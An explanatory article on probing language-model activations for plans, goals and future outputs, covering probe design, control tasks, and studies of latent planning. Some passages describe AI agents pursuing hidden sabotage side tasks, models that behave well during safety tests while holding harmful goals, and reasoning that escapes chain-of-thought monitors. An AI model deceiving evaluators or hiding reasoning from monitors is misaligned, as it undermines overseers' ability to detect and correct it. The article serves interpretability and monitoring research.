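# Probing language models for goals and plans, and whether the measurement changes the behaviour

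## What are probes, plans and goals in a language model?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A probe is a second, much smaller model that researchers train to identify some property from the numbers the large model computes in making each prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method back to studies of language, most of them from 2016 to 2019, which tested whether those numbers revealed properties such as a word's grammatical category or a sentence's length. Newer studies use probes to look for what the model will write or do later, and some look for what it is trying to bring about.

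A rhyme makes the question concrete. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the company Anthropic, the opening line of a couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Suppose one stops the model after the first line, before it has written "His". Is "rabbit" already represented somewhere inside it? The model might improvise, writing a sensible line word by word and looking for a rhyme only when the line is nearly over. Or it might settle on "rabbit" at the start and build a line that arrives there. The finished couplet would look the same. (Lindsey and colleagues found words fixed in advance in about half of the poems they examined, so either the model improvised the others or their tools missed the plan.)

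### How a model gets to the next word

The model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or special characters such as the line break. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The list that the model computes at one layer for one token is called an activation. Each layer takes as input the token's running activation, which researchers call the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, while other layers work on each position separately.

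After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the newest token into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means a higher probability. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

This loop doesn't require the model to look further ahead than the next token, but the model's architecture allows it. When the model reaches the end of the second line, its attention layers can retrieve information it computed at the line break. A representation of "rabbit" at the line break could therefore be of little use for predicting "His" but help the model predict the rhyme seven words later. An activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so whatever a probe finds at the line break cannot have come from the second line, which hasn't been written yet. However, a powerful enough probe might predict "rabbit"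 from the carrot and the rhyme even if the model had not computed that word itself.

The simplest probe is a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe has hidden layers or attention and can compute more than a weighted sum. For the couplet, a researcher would collect activations at the line break from many poems, record which rhyme word the model went on to write in each, and train the probe to predict that word from the activation. If the probe also predicts the word for poems it was not trained on, the rhyme word is decodable from the activations. A property can be decodable even if the model does not use it.

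### Plans and goals

A plan is a model's representation of an output or sequence of actions that it has not yet produced. A goal is an outcome that organises choices across different situations. Neither definition implies that a model wants things as a person does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that people attribute goals because it helps them explain and predict behaviour.

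One experiment puts a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in a maze drawn in text characters. The model moves one square at a time, and its goal is to reach a marked square. A plan is a sequence of moves for getting there, such as "up, up, right". If someone moves a wall, the plan should change but the goal should stay the same.

An agent could have a plan without having a goal, or the reverse. An agent that has memorised a route and replays it has a plan, and a probe could read its next three moves from its activations. But if the marked square moves, the agent still walks to the old spot. A second agent stores no route and on each turn steps towards wherever the marked square is. It pursues the same outcome in every open layout, but it contains no sequence of moves for a probe to find. In an open grid the two agents might make exactly the same moves.

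Evidence of a plan is not enough to establish a goal. To support a claim about a goal, researchers have to vary the situation and show that the same outcome keeps guiding the model's choices. For example, decoding "rabbit" from a probe at a line break gives evidence about one word in one poem. It doesn't show whether the model is trying to please its reader or do anything else that would carry over to the next conversation. The terminology adds confusion because some researchers call the planned word itself the model's "goal".

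For plans there is a definition strict enough to test. It comes from Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, and concerns latent planning, meaning planning that the model does not write down. Take an input of n tokens, and suppose that the model will produce some token or concept t at position n + k, with k greater than 1, so that at least one other token comes in between. The model is planning if it has an internal representation of t that meets two conditions:

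- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce t at that later position.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write words in between that prepare the way for t.

One test sentence is "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and the model has to write the article before the noun. If an internal representation of "accountant" causes the model to write "an" rather than "a", and then to write "accountant", the representation satisfies both conditions.

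The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" is a contrasting example. The model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would be forward planning. But the word in between, "is", is predictable without knowing the capital of Texas. Unless the representation of "Austin" helps to produce "is", there is no backward planning, and on this definition the model has not planned.

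Earlier studies often counted successful decoding as planning, so Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard. They give the counterexample of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, even though continuing the series takes no planning.

The counterexample seems right, and it is a good reason to require that a plan play a causal role. The backward condition is more debatable. If a model settled on its final answer before writing a page of justification, that might interest a safety researcher even if the answer had no influence on the page. The condition is also hard to measure because, as Hanna and Ameisen concede, it is difficult to quantify whether a run of words allows for one particular ending or many. Still, the term "latent plan" is most useful when reserved for an unwritten representation of a later output that helps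 cause both that output and the words leading to it. A representation that meets only the forward condition can be described in weaker terms.

### Decodable, used and edited

A toy model with three numbers per activation makes the difference between reading and using exact. Let the activation be h = (1, 2, 5). Let the model compute the score for some output, "rabbit" perhaps, by weighting the three entries with u = (1, −1, 0) and adding them up:

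u·h = (1 × 1) + (−1 × 2) + (0 × 5) = −1

Now suppose a researcher trains a linear probe that learns to output the third entry, which here is 5. If that entry is large whenever the text concerns animals, the probe will detect animal topics very well, so the topic is decodable. But the model gives the entry a weight of 0, so changing it from 5 to 500 would leave the score at −1.

Adding 3 to the first entry instead changes the activation to (4, 2, 5) and raises the score to 4 − 2 = +2. A representation is causally used if changing it changes the output in the expected way, which is true here of the first entry but not the third. The probe could not have revealed this, so the researcher had to make an edit, overwriting a number while the model was running. Computing the probe's answer only reads the activation, so it left the activation at (1, 2, 5) and the score at −1.

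The same arithmetic shows how an edit can mislead. If d is the change that the researcher makes to the activation, the new score is

u·(h + d) = u·h + u·d

and the edit matters only through the last term. With d = (3, 3, 0) the researcher has altered both of the entries on which the score depends, and the score does not move, because the two effects cancel. An edit without effect is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores what the researcher edited. A weight of 0 also concerns a single output. In a real model, later layers or later tokens may read the third entry for some other purpose, so "unused" always means unused for whatever the experimenters happened to measure.

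Real activations have thousands of entries, and researchers don't know u in advance. Barez and colleagues therefore advise that a probe can flag deceptive reasoning, but that a targeted intervention is needed to check whether the flag is a false alarm.

### Why look inside at all

Observing a model's behaviour usually takes less time and fewer resources than examining its internals. But Arghal and colleagues describe two ways behaviour can be misleading about an agent's goals. An agent that keeps missing a target may have the goal of reaching it but lack the ability. And an agent with a harmful goal may behave well as long as doing so serves that goal, for instance during a safety test.

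In their maze, the agent fetched the key in every run when a locked door blocked the way. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. The agent may have come to treat the key as a small goal in its own right, or it may have misjudged whether it would need the key. Its moves are consistent with both explanations, and more runs of the same maze might not show which is correct.

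A newer reason concerns written reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, explains that it is now typical to have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and chain of thought. The chain of thought helps a monitor only if it contains the reasoning that matters.

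That is becoming less certain. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the problem to ordinary progress. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing any steps, and some architecture changes add to the effect. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with better prediction. Drawing on AISI's own tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

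*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the institute's figures for mathematics. Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

If a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, a chain of thought that shows nothing worrying is less reassuring. This ability doesn't show that the model is hiding anything, and OpenAI treats it as an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor. Probes look attractive as a supplement to reading the chain of thought because unwritten reasoning still has to pass through the model's activations.

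### Four ways to measure

People who want to know what a model plans or aims at can do four things, and these differ in what they touch.

Reading means computing something from the activations without changing them. Researchers train the probe while the large model is frozen, meaning that its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. The probe's output goes to the researcher and not back into the model.

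Editing means changing the activations during a run, like adding 3 in the toy example. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations to shift the output in a particular way. In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation with the one from another run and checks whether the output changes.

Retraining changes the weights themselves. A developer might, for example, reward a model whenever a probe scores its activations as honest.

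A researcher can ask a model what its goals are, or tell it that someone is monitoring its answers. Both affect the model through the text it receives.

An observer effect is a change in a system caused by measuring it. The toy example shows where one could occur. Reading h changes neither h nor u. Editing replaces h for a single run. Retraining can change u, and how the model computes h, in every later run. A question or an announcement changes the words from which the model computes h. Researchers often combine these methods. If they ask a model about its goals and probe its activations while it answers, the question changes the input even though the probe changes nothing.

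## How is a probe built, and how is it kept from solving the task itself?

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a simple classifier, which they called a probe, to each layer of image-recognition networks. Each probe was trained on the network's activations, and this training did not change the network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error rate on new images fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the deepest layer probed. The categories became easier to predict at almost every successive layer, although the network had been trained only to get its final answer right.

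Researchers still build probes for language models in much the same way. The difficulty is that the probe is also trained, so it may learn to do the task itself.

### From a property to a score

A researcher starts by defining the property precisely enough to label examples. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect deception, but deception depends on intent, which is hard to establish in a language model. They instead targeted knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. For training, they mostly used conversations in which the statement contradicts something already established in the text, so that the same label is right for any competent model.

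The dataset has 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a falsehood. It also controls for length and number of messages, because a probe that can only tell long conversations from short ones might otherwise appear to detect lies.

Next the researcher runs the frozen model on each example and saves the activations from a chosen layer and token. A property may be readable at one layer but not another, so researchers usually try several. Hollinsworth and colleagues saved activations from six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, and their simplest probes used only those at the last token of the conversation.

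The standard linear probe for a yes-or-no property is logistic regression:

s = w·h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight for each of its entries, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)), where y is +1 if the property is present and −1 if it is absent. An example with s = 2 has a loss of 0.13 if the property is present and 2.13 if it is absent. A probe that always outputs s = 0, which is equivalent to guessing, has a loss of 0.69 per example.

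When there are more than two possible labels, such as all the rhyme words in a set of poems, each label k gets its own weights and its own score s_k = w_k·h + b_k. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(s_k) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

Alain and Bengio point out that training a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best.

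A still simpler method needs no such search. The researcher averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

d = mean(h | property present) − mean(h | property absent)

The score of a new activation h is d·h. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built probes this way for four affective states, one running from sad to happy. They had each of eight models answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposite instructions, and averaged the activations over the words of each response. They divided each entry of d by its variance within the two groups, so that noisy entries would count for less.

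That division can change how the probe classifies an activation. Suppose the happy responses average (4, 2, 5) and the sad ones (1, 2, 3). Then d = (3, 0, 2), and the point halfway between the averages scores 15.5. A new activation of (3, 7, 2) scores 13, so it is classified as sad. But if the third entry has a variance of 4 and the others a variance of 1, the direction becomes (3, 0, 0.5). The halfway point then scores 9.5 and the new activation scores 10, so it is classified as happy.

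Such a direction might track the instruction rather than the state. Martorell and Bianchi therefore generated new responses under similar instructions and deleted the instruction before reading the activations. The responses written under the "high" instruction still scored higher in all 32 combinations of model and state, and the difference was significant in 31. The probes therefore can't have been detecting the instruction itself, though they might still be detecting cheerful wording.

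Finally, the researcher tests the probe on examples not used in training. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shifted data, which differ in kind from the training examples, are a harder test than held-out examples of the same kind.

### Probes that compute more

A linear probe cannot detect every property that an activation encodes. Suppose a property is present when two entries of the activation have the same sign, so that (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are positive cases and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are negative ones. Whatever the probe's weights, its scores for the two positive cases average to its bias b, and so do its scores for the two negative cases. It therefore cannot score both positive cases above both negative ones.

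A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, can do this because it has a hidden layer. One hidden unit computes max(0, x + y) and another max(0, −x − y). Their sum is 2 for both positive cases and 0 for both negative ones. In general the score is

s = w₂·ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and each row of W₁ feeds one hidden unit. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 256 hidden units.

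Other probes gain by reading more tokens. Each activation carries information from earlier tokens, but in compressed form, so, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains, combining positions can recover a signal that no single position keeps. The easiest way to combine them is to average. An attention probe instead learns how much each token should count, using a trained vector q:

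a_t = e^(q·h_t) / Σ_j e^(q·h_j)

z = Σ_t a_t h_t

The probe then applies a classifier, often a linear one, to the weighted average z. The vector q adds only as many parameters as an activation has entries. The version in *ReLope* (2026) starts with q near zero, which gives all tokens nearly equal weight, so it is close to plain averaging at first. Training then adjusts the weights.

Attention pooling, in which the probe learns which tokens to weight, can also do worse than averaging over tokens. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that it consistently did so in tests on unbalanced data. If informative examples are rare, the probe gets little training signal about which tokens matter.

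The largest probes read across both tokens and layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial probe is a small transformer, the same kind of network as the language model. It alternates between attention across tokens and attention across the six layers. They also adapted a covariance probe, which combines the layers at each token and measures which entries rise and fall together over the text. The table compares the four probes on one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, by AUROC on 5,000 held-out conversations.

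| Probe | What it reads | Trainable parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last token, each layer separately | 24,582 | 0.925 |
| MLP | Last token, each layer separately | 6,294,534 | 0.956 |
| Covariance | Many tokens, six layers together | 3,178,881 | 0.997 |
| Axial | Many tokens, six layers together | 7,347,969 | 0.998 |

The covariance probe beats the MLP even though it has half as many parameters, so what a probe reads seems to matter at least as much here as its size. The advantage was less reliable on shifted data. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an agent works on a hidden side task alongside its official one. On most of the larger models, all four probes scored within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where the axial and covariance probes scored 0.98 and the linear probe scored 0.89.

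### Control tasks

If a probe is used only as an alarm, it hardly matters whether the model represented the sabotage as such or the probe derived it from other clues, but the difference matters a great deal for a claim about what the model represents. A weak probe may miss a property that the model stores nonlinearly, but a strong one may compute the property from other contents of the activation, as the hidden layer did with the two signs, and so succeed even if the model never computed it. This second risk is greatest when the activations are read by a language model that answers questions about them in sentences.

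In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can do by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a fixed random label, so "dog" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, because they were assigned at random for the experiment. To get them right, a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.

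Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For a linear probe and an MLP with one hidden layer, it came to

linear: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

MLP: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The MLP scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on parts of speech and 21.6 points higher on meaningless labels. Its part-of-speech score is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe also memorised enough of the meaningless labels to reach 71.2% on them.

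Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular remedy at the time, slightly lowered selectivity, to 4.1.

The choice of probe is less clear on a harder task. Hewitt and Liang also tested probes on finding, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on its control. The MLP scored 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7. The researchers suggest that a bilinear probe can't extract some information about sentence structure, which might justify using an MLP. The selectivity figures don't show how much of the MLP's extra 3.3 points came from ELMo.

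Random labels are a useful control only if a probe can still predict them using the suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a written chain of thought will succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position. One of the controls shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, so position alone could not explain their scores.

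*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that random labels have nothing to do with the representations. An activation that clearly identifies a word makes any label attached to that word easier to learn, so a high score on random labels partly reflects the activation. The paper's own probe, which works by prompting a language model, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

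### The information argument

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that selectivity penalises probes for memorising, which is part of knowing a language. Control tasks also remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random label in a control task never changes, so no probe can do better on that task than a lookup table.

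They propose to define what a probe measures as mutual information. If T is the label and R the activation,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so every probe gives a minimum estimate of the information, and the best probe gives the closest estimate. On this view researchers should use the strongest probe they can train.

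But the same mathematics undermines the exercise. The model computes R from the sentence S, and processing cannot add information:

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

A model's activations cannot contain more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does. Under mild assumptions they contain just as much, because each sentence produces different activations and a perfect probe could recover the words from them. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the model.

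The remaining question is how easily a probe can extract the property. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion and the same picture printed as computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone standing in front of the lion. Similarly, the deeper layers of ResNet-50 cannot add information about the image, but they make its category much easier to extract.

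Pimentel and colleagues left open how to measure ease of extraction. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) had proposed one way, which is to count the bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. The total reflects both the probe's mistakes and the effort of fitting it, so it is higher for a property that only a complicated probe can recover.

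I find the inequality convincing, but a weaker objection to probes for plans than to probes for grammar. An English sentence largely determines its parts of speech, whichever model processes it, but the rhyme a model will choose also depends on the model. A probe working only from the words would therefore have to imitate that model's choices.

### Baselines and splits

The information argument also shows why a raw-input baseline is useful. The researcher trains a second probe on the text, or on word vectors that ignore context, and counts only what the activations add. Pimentel and colleagues did this for BERT, a language model from 2018. A probe on BERT's activations reduced uncertainty about an English word's part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23, while context-free word vectors reduced it to 0.39. BERT improved on the word vectors in only five of the eleven languages tested. In theory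 BERT cannot do worse than the word vectors, so the cases where it did reflect imperfect probes and limited data. The same baseline can reveal when a probe on a newer model relies on clues in the wording.

An untrained model is another useful comparison, because random weights can already rearrange the input in ways that help a probe. Hewitt and Liang ran a linear probe on a version of ELMo whose context layers had never been trained, and it reached 96.3% accuracy, against 97.2% for the first trained layer. ELMo's second layer scored 96.6%, barely above the untrained version, but its selectivity was 31.4 against 20.6, which means its probe relied less on recognising individual words. The accuracy gap between trained and untrained models can be much wider. For probes that classify short stories, *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) found that resetting all the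 model's weights left about 40% of the relative accuracy.

Researchers can also vary the probe's capacity and report all the results. If a probe with ten hidden units does as well as one with a thousand, the larger probe's extra capacity doesn't explain its success. Barez and colleagues advise caution about claiming that the model encodes a property when only the largest probe succeeds. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) limits capacity less arbitrarily by giving the probe the same form as one of the model's own attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The result is an estimate of what such a head could extract.

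Splitting the data carefully between training and test sets prevents a probe from succeeding by memorisation. On Hewitt and Liang's control task, memorisation helps only with test words that also occurred in training. If every word had appeared in only one of the two sets, the probes could have done no better than chance. For couplets, all the poems whose first line ends in "grab it" should go into the same set, or the probe can learn that "rabbit" tends to follow. Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise ensured that no validation conversation came from the same source prompt as a training conversation.

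### Why linear probes work so often

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute the success of weighted sums to the architecture, even though language models contain many nonlinear steps. To score the token "France", the model multiplies its final activation by fixed weights, just as the toy model in the previous section computed u·h. "I went to Paris" and "I visited Marseille" may produce very different activations, but to give "France" the same score, they must have the same value of u·h. Whatever carries "France" to the output therefore lies in a part of the activation that all these contexts share. Attention layers also use fixed linear maps to transform the information they move between tokens, so the argument applies there too.

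The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. It covers features that a linear map can decode, a condition that Saurez and colleagues include in their definition of a feature. It doesn't establish which properties meet that condition. For example, an attention layer could copy the two signs from the earlier example to a later token, where a nonlinear layer compares them. The model would then use a property that no linear probe could find in the original activation.

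As an example, they trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The MLP read the answer from the activations with about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations was about 20% accurate. In some other runs, the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. A failed linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a property, particularly at a layer followed by more nonlinear processing.

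### Predicting the activation from the property

Even a selective probe leaves open how much of the activation the property accounts for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this by reversing the prediction. Their encoding probe takes a list of known features, such as the word and its grammatical role, and predicts the activation by ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. They measure the share of the variation that the prediction misses:

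unexplained variance = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

SS_res is the sum of the squared errors, and SS_tot is the sum of the activations' squared deviations from their average. The researchers then leave out one group of features, fit the regression again and see how much the unexplained share rises. Suppose the share is 0.40 with all the features, 0.55 without word identity and 0.41 without grammar. Grammar would then account for very little beyond what the words explain, even if an ordinary probe could decode it well.

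Predicting features from activations can give quite a different impression from predicting activations from features. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But in the reverse direction, removing the features for speech sounds left more of the activations unexplained than removing the speaker's identity did. In BERT, grammatical features improved the prediction of activations even when word vectors were already included, so the words alone do not explain why probes can decode grammar.

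An encoding probe could also help with the rabbit couplet. A researcher would predict the activation at the line break from the first line's topic and ending, then check whether adding the coming rhyme word improves the prediction. An improvement would be hard to attribute to the mention of a carrot if the other features described the first line well, but that condition is difficult to meet. Shen and colleagues warn that a feature's measured contribution depends on how richly the researcher has described it, and that ridge regression may miss nonlinear relationships. Like an ordinary probe, their method finds only associations.

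## Can probes predict what a model will write later?

Probes can predict much of what a model has yet to write, from its next few words to the length of its answer. It is harder to tell how much of this the model has prepared in advance, because the text so far is often a good predictor too.

### The next few words

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict the tokens after the next one from a single activation in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The activation at "in" has to carry information about "New", because the model is about to write it. They tested whether "York" and "City" could also be predicted from that activation.

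They tried four methods. One linear model predicted the later token directly. Another predicted the final-layer activation at the later position, which GPT-J's output layer then turned into a token. The other two methods transplanted the activation into a run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt and let the model continue. One used a generic phrase as the prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and the other used a sequence of ten vectors trained to draw the information out. The table shows how often each method, at its best layer, gave the same token as GPT-J.

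| Method | Next token | 1 further | 2 further | 3 further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant, trained prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| Transplant, generic prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Linear, via later activation | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Linear, direct | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |

The paper's headline figure of 48% is the trained prompt's accuracy one token beyond the next. It comes only from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The transplant methods also gave the model the tokens in between, so to produce "York" it had both the activation and the word "New". That probably explains why the generic prompt became more accurate for tokens further ahead, while the linear methods, which had only the activation, became less accurate. The activation did help, since the trained prompt was more than twice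 as accurate as guessing from the preceding word. But the accuracy a linear probe can get from one activation alone is closer to 29%.

### Predictable text and preparation

The series 0, 2, 4, 6 from Hanna and Ameisen shows how a future token can be decodable even if the model has done nothing to prepare for it. Suppose one entry of the model's activation holds the current number, v. To continue, the model only has to compute v + 2. A linear probe can take the same entry, add a constant, and predict the number k places ahead:

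v + 2k

At v = 4 and k = 3, the probe correctly predicts 10, even though the model has not computed 10. The probe learned the rule of the sequence from its training examples and applied it three times. Training a second probe on the visible text would reveal the problem, because that probe would score just as well. A control task with random labels would miss it, because the original probe is about as simple as a probe can be.

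"New York City" is a less artificial case. To write "New", the model presumably represents the city, and a probe could predict "York" from that representation. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, use the term "breadcrumbs" for information that the model computes because it helps with the present token, and that happens to help later too. They use "pre-caching" for the alternative, in which the model computes something for later tokens even though it doesn't help with the present one. A representation of "rabbit" at the line break would be pre-caching if it didn't help predict "His".

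A successful probe is compatible with both explanations, so Wu and colleagues changed the training instead. Ordinary training adjusts the model's computation at each position to reduce its errors there and at every later position that draws on it. The total adjustment follows

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

where ℓ_j is the prediction error at position j and θ_i stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i. The terms with j > i are the training signal for preparing ahead. Myopic training deletes them. The model can still look back at earlier activations, but training never rewards it for making those activations useful to later tokens. The resulting rise in error, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

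Wu and colleagues first built a task that requires preparation. The model receives a random number x at each position and sometimes has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing each sine as its number arrives does not help with the current output but makes the later sum easy. When the sum was required 30% of the time, a small transformer with ordinary training had a normalised error of 0.003. With myopic training the error was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Linear probes recovered sin(10x) for the current number from the ordinary model after its first layer. The probes could not have computed it from x themselves, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship.

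On ordinary text, myopic training raised the loss only slightly. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier tokens reached 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier tokens therefore did not depend on pre-caching. In the Pythia family, pre-caching mattered more as models grew from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, though even the largest of these is small by current standards.

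The gap also depends on the text. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on children's stories and got losses of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about equally well on both, so the myopic models were not missing simple syntax. Rofin and colleagues describe another way for a model to acquire information it does not immediately need. The model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at some positions also runs at others.

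They then examined Gemma 2, a larger model from Google, and trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. These maps relied more on features that mainly affected the next token than on features with a large effect on later tokens. This favours breadcrumbs as an explanation for short-range results such as those in *Future Lens*.

Rofin and colleagues conclude that such look-ahead does not arise from implicit planning, but the same representation could be both a breadcrumb and part of a plan. In the "accountant" example, a representation of the coming noun helps the model choose the next token, "an". This representation could be a breadcrumb by Wu and colleagues' definition, and it also does what Hanna and Ameisen require of a plan.

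### Properties of a whole response

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict six properties of a response from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

| Kind of property | What the probe predicts | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Length of the response in tokens | not applicable |
| Structure | Number of steps in a maths solution | not applicable |
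| Content | Which of four animals appears in a story | 25% |
| Content | Which of five answers the model picks after explaining | 20% |
| Behaviour | Whether the answer to a hard question will be correct | 50% |
| Behaviour | Whether the verdict on a statement will match the truth | 50% |

Dong and colleagues used eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four tuned to follow instructions and four base models without that tuning. The probes were MLPs with one hidden layer. They did clearly better than guessing on all four classification tasks. For length and number of steps, their predictions correlated strongly with the outcomes in the tuned models and more weakly in the base models. Scores fell when the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on another, but stayed above the baseline. The probes needed only about 8 hidden units for behaviour, 16 for structure and 32 for content,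 which makes it less likely that they were computing the answers themselves.

The first word of a response can reveal the property that a probe is meant to predict. If a model is about to reply in French, a probe could identify the language just by detecting that the next word is "oui" rather than "yes". Dong and colleagues therefore chose properties that the first token does not reveal, for instance by telling the model to explain before answering. The prompt can still contain clues. A story that opens beside a pond is more likely to include a frog, so a probe could beat random guessing by detecting only the pond, which makes random guessing too weak a baseline.

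The probes for length and animal worked better on larger models within each of four families, whose models ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. But a larger model from one family was not necessarily easier to predict than a smaller model from another.

Dong and colleagues also followed two properties, the animal and the correctness of an answer, through the response. Accuracy was high at the start, dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end. They suggest that the model first forms an outline, then concentrates on local wording, and finally returns to the larger plan. But the probes were trained on activations from the end of the prompt, so accuracy may have dipped simply because the model stores the same information differently halfway through a sentence. Accuracy for the animal would probably rise near the end anyway, because the story so far narrows down the possibilities.

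Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their response or name the animal in advance. The base models did about as well as chance or worse, and the tuned models did only slightly better. The probes did far better than either, which suggests that the activations contain information the models cannot readily report. However, the comparison favours the probes, because they had been trained on many examples with known outcomes.

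Hanna and Ameisen dispute that any of this amounts to planning. They repeated the animal experiment with the openings of 1,000 children's stories, keeping only those for which the model chose one of its four most common animals. On Llama-3-8B, their probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases, at every layer but the first. These scores are close to the original result. On several of the Qwen-3 models, the probes scored below 0.5.

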